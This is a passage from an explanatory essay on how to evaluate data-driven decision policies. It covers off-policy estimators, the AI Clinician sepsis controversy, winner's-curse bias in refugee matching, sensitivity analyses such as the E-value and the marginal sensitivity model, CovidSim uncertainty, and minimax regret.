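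Suppose a model fitted to earlier students predicts a 60% chance of passing for students with poor attendance who have a tutor, and 80% for students with good attendance who don't. The estimated pass rate under the new rule is (4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.72. Half of the students passed under the lottery, so the new rule looks much better. But this calculation ignores the ten students' actual results, so its accuracy depends entirely on the model's.

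*Inverse probability weighting* needs no model. It uses only the students whose treatment happened to match the new rule, and divides each outcome by p, the probability that the lottery gave that student the action they got:

V(weighting) = (1/n) × sum over matching students of Y / p

Student 1 had a one in four chance of getting a tutor, so this student represents four students and gets a weight of 4. Students 5 and 6 each get a weight of 2. The estimate is (4 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.60. By chance, the weights add up to 8 rather than 10. Many researchers would divide by 8 instead, which gives 0.75. This second estimate is slightly biased in small samples but usually varies less between samples.

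The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the direct method and uses the matching students to correct the model's errors. With A as the action a student actually got, it is:

V(doubly robust) = V(direct) + (1/n) × sum over matching students of (Y - m(X, A)) / p

The model gave student 1 a 60% chance of passing and the student passed, an error of 0.4. The errors for students 5 and 6 are 0.2 and -0.8. The estimate is 0.72 + (4 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 - 2 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.76. In large samples this estimator is right if either the model or the assignment probabilities are right, hence its name. After a lottery the assignment probabilities are known, so a bad model makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

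### When few cases match

Student 1 is the only student with poor attendance who had a tutor. If student 1 had failed, the weighting estimate would have been 0.20 instead of 0.60, and the doubly robust estimate would have been 0.36 instead of 0.76. A single exam result therefore determines whether the new rule looks better or worse than the lottery. Poor overlap makes estimates this sensitive to individual results. If the chance of getting a tutor were 1%, a student who got one would have a weight of 100.

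If the school had never tutored anyone with poor attendance, there would be no tutored students in that group to weight, but the direct method would still return 0.72, because a model will produce a prediction for any input. Re-analysis can estimate the value only of actions that people sometimes took in similar cases, and only if the researcher understands how they chose. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) write in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried". They add that nobody should expect an AI system to find a brilliant treatment in records of doctors who never used it. It may, however, find which of the doctors' own decisions worked best.

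### The AI Clinician

Matching is much rarer when a policy makes a series of decisions. The best-known case is sepsis, a severe infection that causes organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) applied reinforcement learning, a method for finding the sequence of actions with the highest long-run reward, to hospital records to recommend doses.

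They started with 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American teaching hospital and divided each into four-hour steps. At each step they sorted the patient into one of 750 states and the doctor's treatment into one of 25 combinations of doses. They scored survival as +100 and death as −100. They built 500 versions of the system, kept the one that most reliably appeared to outperform doctors on held-back patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. Using a form of inverse probability weighting, they estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors' policy. They reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, later repeated the estimated benefit as a forecast, citing a potential fall in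 mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

For a series of decisions, each patient's weight is the product of one factor per step. If the new policy always recommends a single dose, the factor is 1/p when the doctor gave that dose, where p is the probability that the doctor would give it, and zero otherwise, so one mismatch removes the patient from the calculation. If doctors give the recommended dose 70% of the time, only about 1% of patients would match at all of 13 steps, and each would have a weight of about 100.

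Gottesman and colleagues demonstrated the problem five months before the AI Clinician paper appeared, and three people, including Komorowski, co-wrote both papers. They trained a similar policy on sepsis patients from the same database. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had nonzero weight. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 overall. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

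With so few patients left, the estimates can favour absurd policies. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, the policy with the highest estimated value was never to give anyone fluids or vasopressors. The only patients who matched it had received neither, and they were less ill to begin with. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) pointed out the same anomaly in the AI Clinician's published results, where a policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions.

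Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations is no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses and got the same U-shaped curve for their trained policy, for random doses and for no treatment. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses are small compared with the largest that doctors give, so the patients with large gaps are mostly the sickest. The direct method also failed, because its estimate for the trained policy was higher than a policy could score even if every patient survived, unless it also shortened their stays.

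Jeter and colleagues also tried to rebuild the system. Their version scored well, but it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that Jeter's group had used a different model and a fraction of the data, and that one patient proves nothing. They agreed that the no-drug policy scores well only because the method keeps the healthiest patients. But they argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited from the same bias, because it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time.

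The objections to the rebuilt version are fair, but the defence of the original estimate is weaker. If an estimator can rank no treatment above normal care because of which patients remain in the analysis, it might overrate or underrate another policy for a related reason. A 5% match rate is also very low when stays average 14 steps. Komorowski and colleagues did not claim the system was safe to use, and described it as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

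The policies themselves are also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states and repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that changing the inputs, time step, reward or random seed could substantially alter a sepsis policy.

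Critics and developers soon agreed on much of this. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) with Komorowski and two other AI Clinician authors. But poor overlap has persisted. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a 2024 study of a sedative, had effective sample sizes of 3 out of 2,531 patients in one group and 8 out of 274 in another, and acknowledged that these were too small to evaluate its policy with reasonable certainty.

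Researchers now make more modest claims. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes its steroid policy as "hypothesis generating" and calls for prospective trials. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describes most such algorithms the same way because they assume there is no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true". *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026) tested how critical care physicians respond to AI advice, but still estimated the value of the recommended treatments from data on past patients.

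### The winner's curse

When too few cases match, researchers often fall back on the direct method, and many use one model both to design a policy and to evaluate it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) measured how common this dual use is in the journal *Management Science*. The researchers looked for papers from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model from data, used it to improve a decision and reported the gain in the abstract. A keyword search returned 875. GPT-5.2 narrowed these to 111 using titles and abstracts, and the researchers read the 111 and kept 55.

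Of the 55 papers, 53 (96%) used a model to estimate what would have happened under the new policy, and 35 of those used the same model that had produced the policy. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the gain, and none of the intervals accounted for the policy having been chosen because it looked good. The 96% rate may not hold elsewhere, because the search covered one journal and selected papers that advertise a gain. But the practice is clearly normal in a leading journal, and 16 of the 53 papers were about healthcare.

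The problem arises from choosing the highest estimate. Suppose that 43 towns are equally good for a particular refugee, and that a model's estimates of the refugee's chance of finding work are typically off by 5 percentage points, too high as often as too low. A program that picks the town with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, by about 11 points on average if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A researcher who uses the same model to evaluate the choice will report those 11 points as a gain.

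More generally, let R(X, a) be the model's error, meaning its prediction minus the true average outcome for people with characteristics X who get action a. The direct method's bias is then:

bias = E[R(X, policy(X))]

R can average zero over people's past decisions and still be large and positive over the new policy's decisions, because the optimiser selects actions with high predictions, and a prediction can be high because of an error. Accuracy and calibration on held-back records offer little reassurance, because they measure errors over past decisions and the optimiser moves away from those decisions. Yet 25 of the 53 papers defended their estimates by citing accuracy, and seven by citing calibration.

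A remedy that seems better is to split the sample, using one half to choose the policy and the other to train a second model that evaluates it. This works if the models' errors are random, because the second model will not repeat the first one's errors. Bastani and colleagues prove that it can fail when the errors are systematic, and they illustrate two causes with an example of each.

The first cause is a model whose shape doesn't match the true relationship. For example, suppose a treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 points at 99% of the maximum dose, and then drops to zero at the maximum. Researchers assign doses completely at random, collect unlimited data and fit a straight line that starts from zero. The line is typically off by less than 6 points. But it keeps rising, so the optimiser recommends the maximum dose and predicts a benefit of 99.5 points, when the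 true benefit is zero. Splitting the sample doesn't help, because a second model trained on separate data would be the same line. Random assignment doesn't help either, because it removes confounding but not the model's other errors.

A more flexible model could fit that curve, but it would need *regularisation*, the second cause, which pulls estimates towards zero or an average to stop the model from fitting noise. Suppose weak English lowers a person's job prospects by 10 points in both town A and town B, and an agency has sent nearly everybody to B. The model has one term for English in general and another for English among people in B. These are almost identical in the data, so regularisation splits the effect evenly between them. The model then correctly predicts a loss of 10 points in B but a loss of only 5 in A. The optimiser therefore sends people with weak English to A, and the model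 predicts a gain of 5 points for each that does not exist. This model can represent the truth, and it is accurate for nearly everyone in the data. A second model would split the effect in the same way. Only many more records from town A would correct the error.

### The dispute over refugee matching

Resettlement agencies in the United States decide where many arriving refugees will live. In 2018 Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed an algorithm that predicts each refugee's chance of employment in each town and assigns people to maximise total predicted employment without exceeding any town's capacity. Published estimates of the employment gains from such algorithms range from 22% to 75%, all based on modelled outcomes.

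Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version in which the true gain was zero. They generated 33,000 past refugees and 1,000 new arrivals, whose characteristics and placements across 43 towns resembled those in the 2018 study. Each person's chance of a job was the average of a personal component and a town component. Some towns were better than others, but by the same amount for everyone, and every town was full. Sending one person to a better town meant sending someone else to a worse one, so no assignment could change overall expected employment.

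On this data, the 2018 method estimated gains of about 60%. It used boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains. Testing the policy with models trained on random resamples of the data, as another refugee study had done, did not reliably remove the bias. Inverse probability weighting was correct on average over 250 repetitions, but individual estimates varied too much to be useful. The simulation shows that the usual evaluation would have estimated a large gain even if the real algorithms failed, though, as Bastani and colleagues say, it does not show that they do fail.

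They sent their criticism to Bansak's group before publishing it, and the group responded with estimates that do not depend on the model being right. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, re-analysed the original data, in which 33.7% of refugees had found work, and an updated set covering all of 2016, in which 34.2% had. These are their main estimates of the gain in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

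| Estimator | Original data | Updated data |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 13.2 (no interval) | 8.4 (no interval) |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (-0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (-7.0 to 15.7) |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (-4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

Bansak and colleagues also varied how they estimated the assignment probabilities, whether they grouped small towns together, and whether they assigned refugees all at once or as they arrived. Every estimate was positive in all ten versions. The weighting estimates ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero in six versions. The doubly robust intervals excluded zero in seven versions and had a lower bound of zero in an eighth. A variant that replaces the assignment probabilities with the match rates seen in each town gave intervals that excluded zero in all ten. The ten versions are not independent, because they reuse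 two overlapping groups of refugees.

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the 2018 results. Their estimates make it less likely that the whole gain was an illusion, since the model-free figures are not consistently lower than the model's. But the intervals are too wide to establish how much of the gain is real. In the original data, the interval for the weighting estimate runs from slightly below zero to twice the gain the model predicted. Some improvement in employment seems likely, and on the newer data the best guess is closer to 8 points than 13.

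The two groups also differ about boosted trees. Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation made their model underestimate real differences in how well towns suit particular people, and that this offset the winner's curse. In the simulation, boosted trees produced the largest false gains. Both could be true, because the simulated towns had no such differences, so any that the model found were noise.

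Even the model-free estimates need assumptions. One is that, among refugees with the same recorded characteristics, past placements were unrelated to job prospects. The researchers support this with statistical checks and conversations with the agency. Another is that one refugee's placement does not affect another's chance of work, which could be false if the algorithm sent many people with similar skills to the same town.

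### Do the estimators pick the right policy?

Researchers can check an estimator in a simulation, where they can run every policy and see its true value. *JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) does this for debt collection. Its simulator generates a million loans at a time, and a lender decides whether to contact each borrower by text, app, phone or a visit, and what discount to offer. The estimators use only the lender's log. In half the runs, the lender also responds to hidden facts about borrowers and visits the hardest cases more often, which creates confounding that cannot be detected from the log.

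Each estimator had to choose the best of four policies: the lender's existing one, visits for everybody, texts for everybody, or texts first and visits for loans more than 90 days overdue. Prado and colleagues measured value both as a score based on the amount recovered, reduced by the first discount offered, and as the cash borrowers paid. Neither measure includes the cost of contacting people. The table shows how often each estimator chose correctly in 40 runs, where random guessing would average 10.

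| Estimator | Score, no hidden confounding | Score, hidden confounding | Cash, no hidden confounding | Cash, hidden confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, simple averages | 27 | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| Doubly robust, boosted trees | 29 | 19 | 17 | 2 |
| Weighting, randomised decisions only | 18 | 16 | 9 | 10 |
| Doubly robust, randomised decisions only | 20 | 19 | 11 | 13 |

The estimators were often wrong even without hidden confounding and with hundreds of thousands of relevant loans. With hidden confounding, those that used the whole log undervalued visits by about a fifth, because visits had gone to borrowers who were already unlikely to pay. This did limited harm when policies were judged by the score, because visiting everybody was the worst policy on that measure. When policies were judged by cash, visiting everybody was the best policy, but the estimators almost never chose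 it, and the simple doubly robust method's regret was 4% to 7% of the best policy's value.

The log contained no sign of the error. The doubly robust method's 90% intervals for the score of the visit policy contained the true value in 35 of 40 runs without hidden confounding, but in only 4 of 40 with it. Comparing methods did not reveal the error either. In a separate set of runs with stronger confounding, five estimators agreed to within a dollar, but all undervalued visits by about $120 per loan, or 44%. They agreed because they used the same table of averages, which makes the direct method, weighting and the doubly robust estimator almost the same calculation. Prado and colleagues did not test methods that put bounds on the effect of hidden confounding.

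The last two rows of the table use only the 8% of decisions that the simulated lender made at random. These estimators showed no detectable bias from hidden confounding, and the randomisation lowered the existing policy's score by only about 0.5%. But the policies selected using them were poor, and after correction for multiple comparisons their regret was not significantly different from that of the simple doubly robust method. The lender had randomised about 59,000 decisions but spread them over 44 combinations of contact and discount, so fewer than 1,500 matched any one of the policies under test. The simulator's settings do not come from a real lender, so the exact success rates will not apply to real lenders. The shortage of matches would arise anywhere, and a lender considering only two or three actions could reduce it by randomising among those alone.

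## Testing how much hidden error would overturn a recommendation

Hidden confounding can bias an estimate without leaving any sign in the data, as it did in the debt collection simulation. Even when analysts cannot measure this bias, they can use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. They relax an untestable assumption step by step and report the point at which the recommendation changes.

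### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Take again the school where 80 of 100 tutored students passed, as did 50 of the 100 without a tutor. Tutoring appears to add 30 percentage points, provided that nothing hidden affects both who gets a tutor and who passes. The *marginal sensitivity model* replaces that proviso with a number, Γ (gamma). It concerns the odds of getting a tutor, meaning the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one. Half of these students had tutors, so the odds that the school's records imply are 1 for everyone. A student's true odds may also depend on facts that nobody recorded, such as keenness. The model assumes that

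1/Γ ≤ true odds / recorded odds ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, a student's true chance of getting a tutor could be anywhere from one in three to two in three.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) turns this limit into an interval by way of inverse probability weighting. If the records imply a probability p for the treatment a student actually got, the student's weight is normally 1/p. With hidden confounding, the correct weight could be anywhere between

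1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/p − 1)

In the school, p is one half, so at Γ = 2 each weight lies between 1.5 and 3 instead of being exactly 2. The weights in each group must still add up to 200, because each group has to represent the whole school. To find the worst case for tutoring, the analyst gives the 20 tutored students who failed the maximum weight of 3, which leaves 1.75 for each of the 80 who passed. The estimated pass rate with tutoring falls from 80% to 70%. Among students without tutors, weights of 2.5 for those who passed and 1.5 for those who failed raise the estimated pass rate from 50% to 62.5%, so the estimated gain from tutoring shrinks from 30 points to 7.5.

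| Γ | Lowest possible gain (points) | Highest possible gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 17 | 42 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 47.5 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 51 |
| 3 | -7 | 53 |

The interval first includes zero at Γ = 2.5, so a hidden cause weaker than this could not account for the whole gain. This value matches the earlier explanation, in which tutoring does nothing and keen students sign up for it. Under that explanation, 130 students would pass with or without a tutor, and 80 of them had one. Of the 70 who would fail either way, only 20 had one, so their odds of having a tutor were 20 to 50, or 0.4. The recorded odds of 1 are 2.5 times as high.

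The exact threshold depends on the method and on the decision. Kallus and Zhou divide by the sum of the weights instead of fixing that sum, which is more cautious and would put the threshold at 2. Later work such as *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the same limit on the odds. If tutoring is worth its cost only when it adds at least 10 points, the recommendation changes at about 1.85, well before the gain disappears. The table also leaves out chance variation, which with 200 students adds about 12 points of uncertainty on either side, even at Γ = 1.

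One way to judge whether 2.5 is large is to leave out a recorded factor, such as attendance, and see how far each student's estimated odds of being tutored move. If they never move by more than a factor of 1.4, a hidden cause would have to affect who gets tutored much more than attendance does to overturn the recommendation. That is somewhat reassuring, but a teacher's unrecorded hunch could easily affect who gets tutored more than anything in the records.

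### The E-value

Medical researchers often report a different threshold, the *E-value*, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017. It starts from the risk ratio, RR, which is the outcome rate with treatment divided by the rate without it. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden cause would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to produce the observed result by itself:

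E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If treated patients recover 1.5 times as often as others, the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75, or 2.37. A hidden trait could then explain the result if it were 2.37 times as common among treated patients and made recovery 2.37 times as likely. The formula comes from a limit on the bias one hidden cause can create. If its risk ratio is a with the treatment and b with the outcome, it can inflate the observed ratio by at most a factor of ab / (a + b − 1). The E-value is the value of a at which this limit equals the observed ratio when a and b are equal. A trait with unequal risk ratios, such as 2 and 3, could also explain the result. The marginal sensitivity model limits only the trait's link with treatment and lets its link with the outcome be as strong as possible.

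Critics, including the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, object that the E-value adds no information to the risk ratio, since it is calculated from nothing else. A study that adjusted for fifty patient characteristics and one that adjusted for none have the same E-value if they report the same risk ratio, although far more confounding probably remains in the second. There is also no general standard for what counts as a large E-value. Several weak hidden causes can together bias a result as much as one strong one, and the E-value doesn't account for other errors, such as bad measurement. Its defenders reply that it is easy to calculate and leads researchers to discuss confounding they might otherwise ignore.

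A high E-value can accompany a wrong conclusion, as it did for hormone replacement therapy. The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, ran an observational study and a randomised trial of the therapy in parallel. Kallus and Zhou recount that women in the observational study who took hormones had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease. Reductions of that size have E-values of 2.7 and 3.4. In the trial, heart disease was more common among women taking hormones, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial early. A common explanation is that women who chose hormones also exercised more and ate better. Other differences that an E-value doesn't account for, such as how long women had been taking hormones, may also have contributed. A threshold shows how much hidden error would change a decision, but not how much there is.

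### Worst-case bounds and cautious policies

An analyst who sets no limit on Γ gets *worst-case bounds*, also called Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. In the school, the 100 students without tutors might all have passed with one, or all failed, so the pass rate if everyone had a tutor could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The rate if nobody had one is between 25% and 75%, so the gain is between −35 and 65 points. For any yes-or-no outcome, this interval is 100 points wide and includes zero, however many records there are. Without a further assumption, it can never justify treating everyone instead of no one, and even assuming that tutoring harms nobody only raises the lower end to zero. Kallus and Zhou describe policy choice based on such bounds as "highly conservative".

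Kallus and Zhou's own method is a compromise between assuming no hidden confounding and allowing any amount. The analyst picks a plausible limit on the confounding, Γ, and a baseline policy, usually current practice. The analyst then calculates each policy's largest possible loss relative to the baseline and chooses the policy with the smallest such loss. The baseline's own loss is zero, so the analyst switches only to a policy that is better even in the worst case. If the school currently tutors nobody, the method recommends tutoring everyone when Γ = 1.5 but recommends no change when Γ = 3. Kallus and Zhou prove that with enough data the chosen policy will do no worse than the baseline, as long as the true confounding is within the chosen limit.

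Kallus and Zhou tested the method on the hormone data, learning policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and scoring them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, with an artificial bonus for treatment to represent benefits such as relief from menopause symptoms. When the bonus was equivalent to roughly 0.7 to 1 point of blood pressure, policies that ignored hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the cautious method did better at moderate values of Γ. With a smaller bonus, the cautious method avoided harm by treating almost no one. With a larger bonus, most women benefited, and caution reduced the benefit more than confounding did. They acknowledge that a planner would not know in advance which situation applied. The trial results also showed which values of Γ worked well, and a planner with such a trial would have much less need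 for the method.

### Using an old trial to judge a new model

A trial of one AI system does not directly measure the effect of its successor, and developers usually update models faster than anyone can run trials. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) calculates limits on a new model's effect by running it on the cases from an older trial. The method needs the correct answer for every case, and the prediction must not influence that answer. It therefore suits diagnosis better than forecasts of events that the user is trying to prevent. It makes four assumptions:

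- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one would have for the same person.
- People rely more on a model that is more accurate for similar cases. Greater accuracy therefore never worsens the outcome when the prediction is correct, and never improves it when the prediction is wrong.
- After a neutral output, such as no alert, the outcome does not depend on how accurate the model is.
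- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

Under the first assumption, patients whom the old model misdiagnosed and the new one diagnoses correctly would do at least as well on average with the new model as they did in the trial. If none of the first three assumptions gives a limit for a case, the calculation uses the minimum or maximum possible outcome, as in worst-case bounds.

The trial data can show that an assumption is false. To test the first assumption, the researcher takes cases where one tested model was right and another was wrong, and compares average outcomes under the two models. If people did better on average under the wrong model, the assumption is false. Passing the test is weaker evidence, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because the test compares averages while the assumption is about each individual. An assumption that held for the tested models may also fail for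 a new one.

Their demonstration used data from a trial in which judges saw risk scores before setting bail, but they simulated the judges' decisions and the outcomes. They scored outcomes from 0 to 1, with higher scores for court appearances and lower scores for bail. The old system flagged 28% of defendants. For a new system that flagged 46%, the bounds were 0.62 and 0.74, about a third as far apart as those from an earlier method, and the true value was 0.73. For a system that flagged 80%, the bounds widened to 0.43 and 0.76, because many more defendants got an alert that nobody like them had received in the trial. The simulated judges relied more on alerts from more precise models, much as the second assumption requires. The demonstration therefore shows how informative the bounds can be if people behave this way, but it doesn't test whether real judges do.

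### Varying a simulator's parameters

A plan that a program finds in a simulator may fail because the simulator's *parameters* (the numbers people put into it) or its *structure* (the equations and rules that use those numbers) are wrong. An analyst can explore errors in the parameters by running the same simulator many times with different plausible numbers, but exploring errors in the structure requires a different simulator.

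The best-known case is Report 9, which Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. It used a simulator called CovidSim to compare policies, and it influenced Britain's decision to impose strict controls on Covid-19. According to *Into the Waves* (Recht, 2026), a critical essay, the report's main estimates for the United Kingdom were 510,000 deaths if nothing was done, 250,000 under "mitigation" (isolating cases and protecting vulnerable people), and 20,000 under "suppression" (much broader restrictions). The estimates had no error bars, and the report concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy.

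*The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) later provided the missing uncertainty estimates for two suppression scenarios. CovidSim has 940 parameters, many of them irrelevant to Covid-19. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers explored 60 and kept the 19 that most affected the predictions. They gave each a range of plausible values and ran the simulator about 3,000 times per scenario.

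In the stricter scenario, Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths. The average across the new runs was almost double that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many. Report 9's figure was near the bottom of the middle 68% of results, so roughly five-sixths of them were higher. The simulator also amplified uncertainty. The standard deviation of the inputs averaged about 20% of their mean, while the standard deviation of predicted deaths was 61% of the mean in the stricter scenario and 39% in the looser one.

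Three parameters accounted for half to two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths: the latent period between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolated, and how much social distancing reduced contact. The modellers had entered the effectiveness of social distancing themselves, so CovidSim could not provide independent evidence for it. Even when the parameters were varied, the simulated epidemics started too slowly in both scenarios, and neither range of predictions captured the recorded deaths well.

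If the only aim was to reduce Covid-19 deaths, errors in these parameters seem unlikely to have reversed the choice between suppression and mitigation. In the stricter scenario, six times the original figure is about 52,000 deaths, still far below the 250,000 that Report 9 predicted for mitigation. But Edeling and colleagues ran only suppression scenarios. A proper test would vary the same parameters under both policies and record how often their ranking changed.

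Recht calls Report 9 "more an advocacy document than a scientific report" and suggests that its parameters might as well have been chosen to make its preferred policy look good. He cites an estimate of about 230,000 actual deaths in the United Kingdom. He also rejects the defence that people failed to follow the policy properly, arguing that a medical treatment works only if patients will take it. Edeling and colleagues, who are more sympathetic, reproduced the original results exactly, though only in one cloud computing environment. They note that Ferguson's team never claimed that its parameters would match deaths in the coming months, and that the report's main message was the need to combine several measures.

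Recht is right that a recommendation should allow for how people will actually behave. But as he acknowledges, nobody knows how many people would have died under mitigation, so the death toll does not show that suppression was the wrong choice. His stronger objection is that Report 9 did not estimate the policy's social and economic harms. Large enough harms might have reversed the recommendation, and varying CovidSim's parameters could not have revealed this because the simulator did not include those harms.

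### Changing the model's structure

Other researchers tried to estimate from data how much each restriction had reduced transmission, and their answers depended on the structure of their models. The usual measure of transmission is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infected person infects. An epidemic grows if R is above 1. Suppose R starts at 3 and a country introduces two restrictions, with effects of 40% and 35%. If each restriction removes its percentage of whatever transmission remains, R falls to 3 × 0.6 × 0.65 = 1.17 and the epidemic still grows. If the percentages refer to separate parts of the original transmission, R falls to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and the epidemic shrinks.

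*How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) compared eight model structures on data about nine measures in 41 countries, using more than 600 combinations of models, data and parameters. To test for hidden causes, the researchers hid one measure at a time from the models and checked whether the estimated effects of the others changed. They dropped two models that did not allow for random changes in transmission. Estimates from the models that did allow for them changed less in this test, and those models also made better predictions for countries held back from the analysis.

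Across the remaining six, closing schools and universities together was consistently among the most effective measures, and stay-at-home orders and mask mandates were among the least effective. Estimates for some limits on gatherings varied substantially. Sharma and colleagues stress that each estimate is a measure's average extra effect on top of the others in force. Stay-at-home orders nearly always came with several other restrictions, so a small estimate does not mean an order would do little by itself. The researchers also warn against treating robust estimates as certain or causal.

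*Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions...* (Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2021) compares two Imperial College models and a combination of them, and reaches a much less reassuring conclusion. In the first model, which used the dates of restrictions, lockdown was the most effective measure in 11 European countries. In the second, which used data on people's movements, lockdown had little or no benefit because R was usually already very low when lockdown began. The second model fitted the data better. In the combined model, banning public events helped but lockdown had no consistent effect.

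The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Sharma and colleagues excluded the first Imperial model before they judged how robust the estimates were, because it does not allow for random changes in transmission. Both papers also give reasons to doubt that stay-at-home orders added much to the measures already in force. The result of a sensitivity analysis depends heavily on which models the analyst includes.

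Part of the difficulty is that people also changed their behaviour voluntarily. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three kinds of method to American data and got quite different estimates. Methods that did not explicitly compare places with and without a measure tended to overestimate its effect, because their estimates included the effect of precautions people were taking anyway.

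The effect of each measure is also hard to estimate because governments introduced many at about the same time. *Uncertainty and Inconsistency of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Intervention Effects* (Müller, Padberg and colleagues, 2025) re-analyses the data behind Germany's official evaluation using nine statistical methods. The official analysis had treated each day's error as independent of the previous day's, although they were strongly related. Correcting this made the confidence intervals much wider. Only a few measures, such as restrictions in public spaces, then had a clear association with transmission, and even their effects were hard to separate from those of other early measures.

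Researchers could have used trials to measure these errors instead of only exploring them, but they ran very few. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* reports that by April 2022 researchers had registered 3,571 trials of drugs for Covid-19 and only 35 of non-drug measures.

### Choosing when the models disagree

A government may have to act before anyone can tell which model is right. One rule it could use is *minimax regret*, which is to choose the policy whose largest regret under any model is smallest. Suppose the school has 200 students, and tutoring one of them costs 0.12 times what a pass is worth. One model predicts that tutoring raises a student's chance of passing by 30 percentage points, and another predicts that it has no effect. The table gives the net gain, measured in passes.

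| Choice | Tutoring adds 30 points | Tutoring does nothing | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor nobody | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Tutor half | 18 | -12 | 18 |
| Tutor everyone | 36 | -24 | 24 |

If the school treats the models as equally likely, it should tutor everyone, for an average gain of 6. Minimax regret favours tutoring half. This rule requires no probabilities, but it is very sensitive to the list of models, and adding a single far-fetched one can change the choice. If someone adds a third model in which tutoring lowers the chance of passing by 30 points, the largest regrets become 36 for tutoring nobody, 42 for tutoring half and 84 for tutoring everyone, so the rule favours tutoring nobody.

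*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to 100 models of the climate and the economy. The models differ in assumptions such as how population and the economy will grow and how much damage warming will do. The researchers found the best emissions path under each model, then tested all 100 paths under all 100 models. The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches zero emissions in 2050. A policy that maximises average welfare, treating every model as equally likely, reaches zero nearly thirty years later.

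The main reason is that emitting too much is a worse mistake than emitting too little. For errors of about 500 billion tonnes of carbon, the average regret from emitting too much was about four times the average from emitting too little, and the maximum regret was about fifteen times as high. The largest regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and economists disagree about whether it does.

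The path with the lowest average regret also reaches zero emissions in 2050, which Rennels and colleagues take as a sign that the result does not depend on focusing on the worst case. This is puzzling, because minimising average regret is mathematically the same as maximising average welfare if both use the same scale, weights and list of policies. Some of the thirty-year difference may therefore come from how the study measures regret or from which candidate paths it includes, rather than from caution about uncertain models.

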